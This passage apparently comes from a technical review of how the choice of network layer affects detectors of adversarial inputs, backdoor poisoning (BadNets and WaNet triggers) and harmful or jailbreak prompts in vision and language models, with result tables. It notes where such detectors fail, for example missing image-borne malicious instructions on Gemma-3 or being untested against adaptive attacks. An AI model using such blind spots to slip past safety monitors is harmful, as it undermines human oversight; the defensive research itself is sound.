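| ImageNet subset, vision transformer | 0.664 | 0.988 | 0.664 | 0.962 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.994 | 0.915 |
| ImageNet subset, VGG-16 | 0.991 | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.800 |
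| Average of all nine combinations | 0.788 | 0.955 | 0.787 | 0.860 |

If half the inputs are attacks, a detector that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.667. The original detector was therefore nearly useless on the vision transformers, even though their hidden features clearly contained a usable difference between attacks and normal inputs. On the ImageNet subset with ResNet-50 or VGG-16, the original features worked almost perfectly and the added networks made detection worse, probably because the compression discarded useful information.

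Mizrahi and colleagues chose the layers fairly, by measuring how well the small networks separated the classes on clean validation images. They then used every layer from a starting point onwards. In ResNet-50, the starting point was the third, fifth or seventh of 16 possible layers, depending on the dataset. But for each experiment they reported results at the threshold with the highest F1 score, which a defender couldn't find without labelled attacks. They also tested only non-adaptive attacks.

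### Backdoors that fade with depth

The right layer can also depend on which labels an attacker gives poisoned examples. Hou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets triggers, which add a small patch to the image, and WaNet triggers, which warp it slightly. They then made two-dimensional plots of the features of 2,000 training images at different layers.

One version of the BadNets attack gave each poisoned image the label of the next class in the list. These images stood out from the clean ones at the sixth and tenth layers but blended in with them deeper in the network. When BadNets used random wrong labels, the poisoned images also stood out in the shallow and middle layers. When the WaNet attack used next-class labels, the poisoned images did not visibly separate from the clean ones at most layers.

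We might expect this from next-class labels. The deep layers have to sort the poisoned images into ten classes, alongside the clean images of those classes, while an earlier layer can respond to the patch itself. In the more familiar attack, every poisoned image gets the same label, so the network doesn't have to spread them out.

These observations come from looking at two-dimensional plots of hundreds of features. Flattening the features this way can hide a separation that exists in the full space, so the plots don't show that WaNet inputs are inseparable from normal ones.

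FLARE, a method by Hou and colleagues, clusters training examples by unusual values from all the hidden layers. Each convolutional layer produces a set of grids of numbers, one grid for each pattern it responds to. From each grid, FLARE keeps only the most unusual value, judged by the mean and variance that the network stored during training.

The deepest layers can interfere with FLARE because clean images form a separate cluster there for each class, and FLARE needs them to form one large group. It therefore removes layers one at a time, starting with the last, until the larger of its two main clusters stays intact over a wide enough range of densities. This doesn't require labels showing which images are poisoned.

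FLARE combines values from different layers but, unlike TED-LaST, doesn't follow how an input changes between them.

### First, middle and last layers of a language model

In language models, choosing a different layer doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* compares probes on three layers of three models. All of them trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval, and the last column shows how many of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, an unfamiliar dataset, they detected:

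| Model | Layer | Accuracy on familiar data | AdvBench prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
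| Qwen2.5-14B | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

A single layer can extract little of a prompt's meaning, so the first layer's high accuracy on familiar data fits the earlier finding that word counts can separate such datasets.

Detection of unfamiliar prompts was highest at the middle layer in two models and at the last layer in the third, Llama. Accuracy on familiar data was highest at the middle layer in all three, though only by a fraction of a point. Choosing the layer by this accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one for Llama and reduced detection from 41.7% to 31.7%.

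Even these differences are hard to interpret. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so a layer would also look better if its probe flagged more prompts of every kind. Results at fixed thresholds also don't show how well each layer's probe ranked the prompts.

### Uncertainty across the prompt

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence for the middle layers. It uses the logit lens, which applies a language model's final step directly to the features of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a probability for every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is, and repeating the calculation at every token shows how the uncertainty changes over the prompt.

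The most useful measure was the direction of this change. One version, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of token pairs in which the entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. For entropies of 3.0, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.1, it falls in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so $\tau=(1-5)/6\approx-0.67$. Reversing their order changes $\tau$ to 0.67 but leaves the average the same.

Nikolenko and colleagues calculated such measures at eight evenly spaced layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, comparing prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT with harmless ones. The trend in entropy separated the two groups much better than its average level did. It worked best at intermediate layers and less well at the last. They report their main results for a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

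This claim is about individual layers, since the trend is across the prompt and not from layer to layer. The last layer may also still contain the information, because entropy reduces thousands of features to one number. A probe that reads those features directly might find the difference.

The method does not require training a classifier, but a defender still needs labelled examples to find out whether entropy rises or falls in a given model over the course of a harmful prompt. It tended to fall in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues used separate data to determine the direction for each model.

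The separation was also weaker for harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style. The entropy trend may therefore partly reflect how people phrase harmful requests. Wang and colleagues used their innocent rewrites to expose the same weakness in probes. Refusal training can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama and Gemma models were base versions, which haven't had that training.

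### Averaging over a range of layers

A defender who doesn't know which layer to trust can average several. SALLIE, the detector that Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, built for models that accept text and images, stores the last token's features for about 65,000 labelled examples. At each layer in a chosen range $\mathcal{L}$, it finds the new input's $k$ nearest neighbours and calculates the share that are malicious, $p^{(l)}$. The score is the average:

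$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}p^{(l)}(x)$$

If three, four and five of an input's five neighbours are malicious at three successive layers, the score is $(0.6+0.8+1)/3=0.8$.

Azov and colleagues chose the range on validation data, which avoids the problem of picking layers by their test results. They looked for the settings that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of normal inputs. They also tested a shared range that they had chosen for two models together, with either a shared threshold or a separate one for each model. The last three columns of the table show F1 scores on the test data:

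| Model and input | Layers chosen for this model | Shared layers and threshold | Shared layers, own threshold | Own layers and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 0–16 of 0–33 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3, images | 17–33 of 0–33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0–15 of 0–31 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 8–15 of 0–31 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 12–23 of 0–23 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
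| SmolVLM2, images | 18–23 of 0–23 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The best range of layers depended on the model and the kind of input. For Gemma-3, it was the first half of the network for text and the second half for images. But choosing layers for each model didn't always help. For images on Phi-3.5, a new threshold raised the score from 0.50 to 0.99, and changing the layers as well lowered it slightly. The last column also uses a new $k$ and a new level of feature compression, so the layers are not the only difference.

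A threshold that works on validation data may still fail on new data. Even with layers and thresholds specific to each model, the detector flagged 6% of normal text inputs on Gemma-3 and 11% of normal images on Phi-3.5, although both had met the 0.1% limit in validation.

Azov and colleagues also tested an earlier method that uses a single layer, chosen with the same validation data. SALLIE had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of normal inputs let through) on all three models, but the difference on Phi-3.5 was small, at 0.875 compared with 0.871. The single-layer method also trains a network to transform the features before comparing them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. None of the attacks in the test data was designed to evade either detector.

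The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. In one group of 140 test attacks, which displayed malicious instructions as images, SALLIE caught every attack on Phi-3.5 but none on Gemma-3. When Azov and colleagues averaged Gemma-3's features over all the tokens instead of using only the last one, SALLIE caught 76%. They couldn't use the same average for text, however, because SALLIE then flagged more than 80% of normal inputs.
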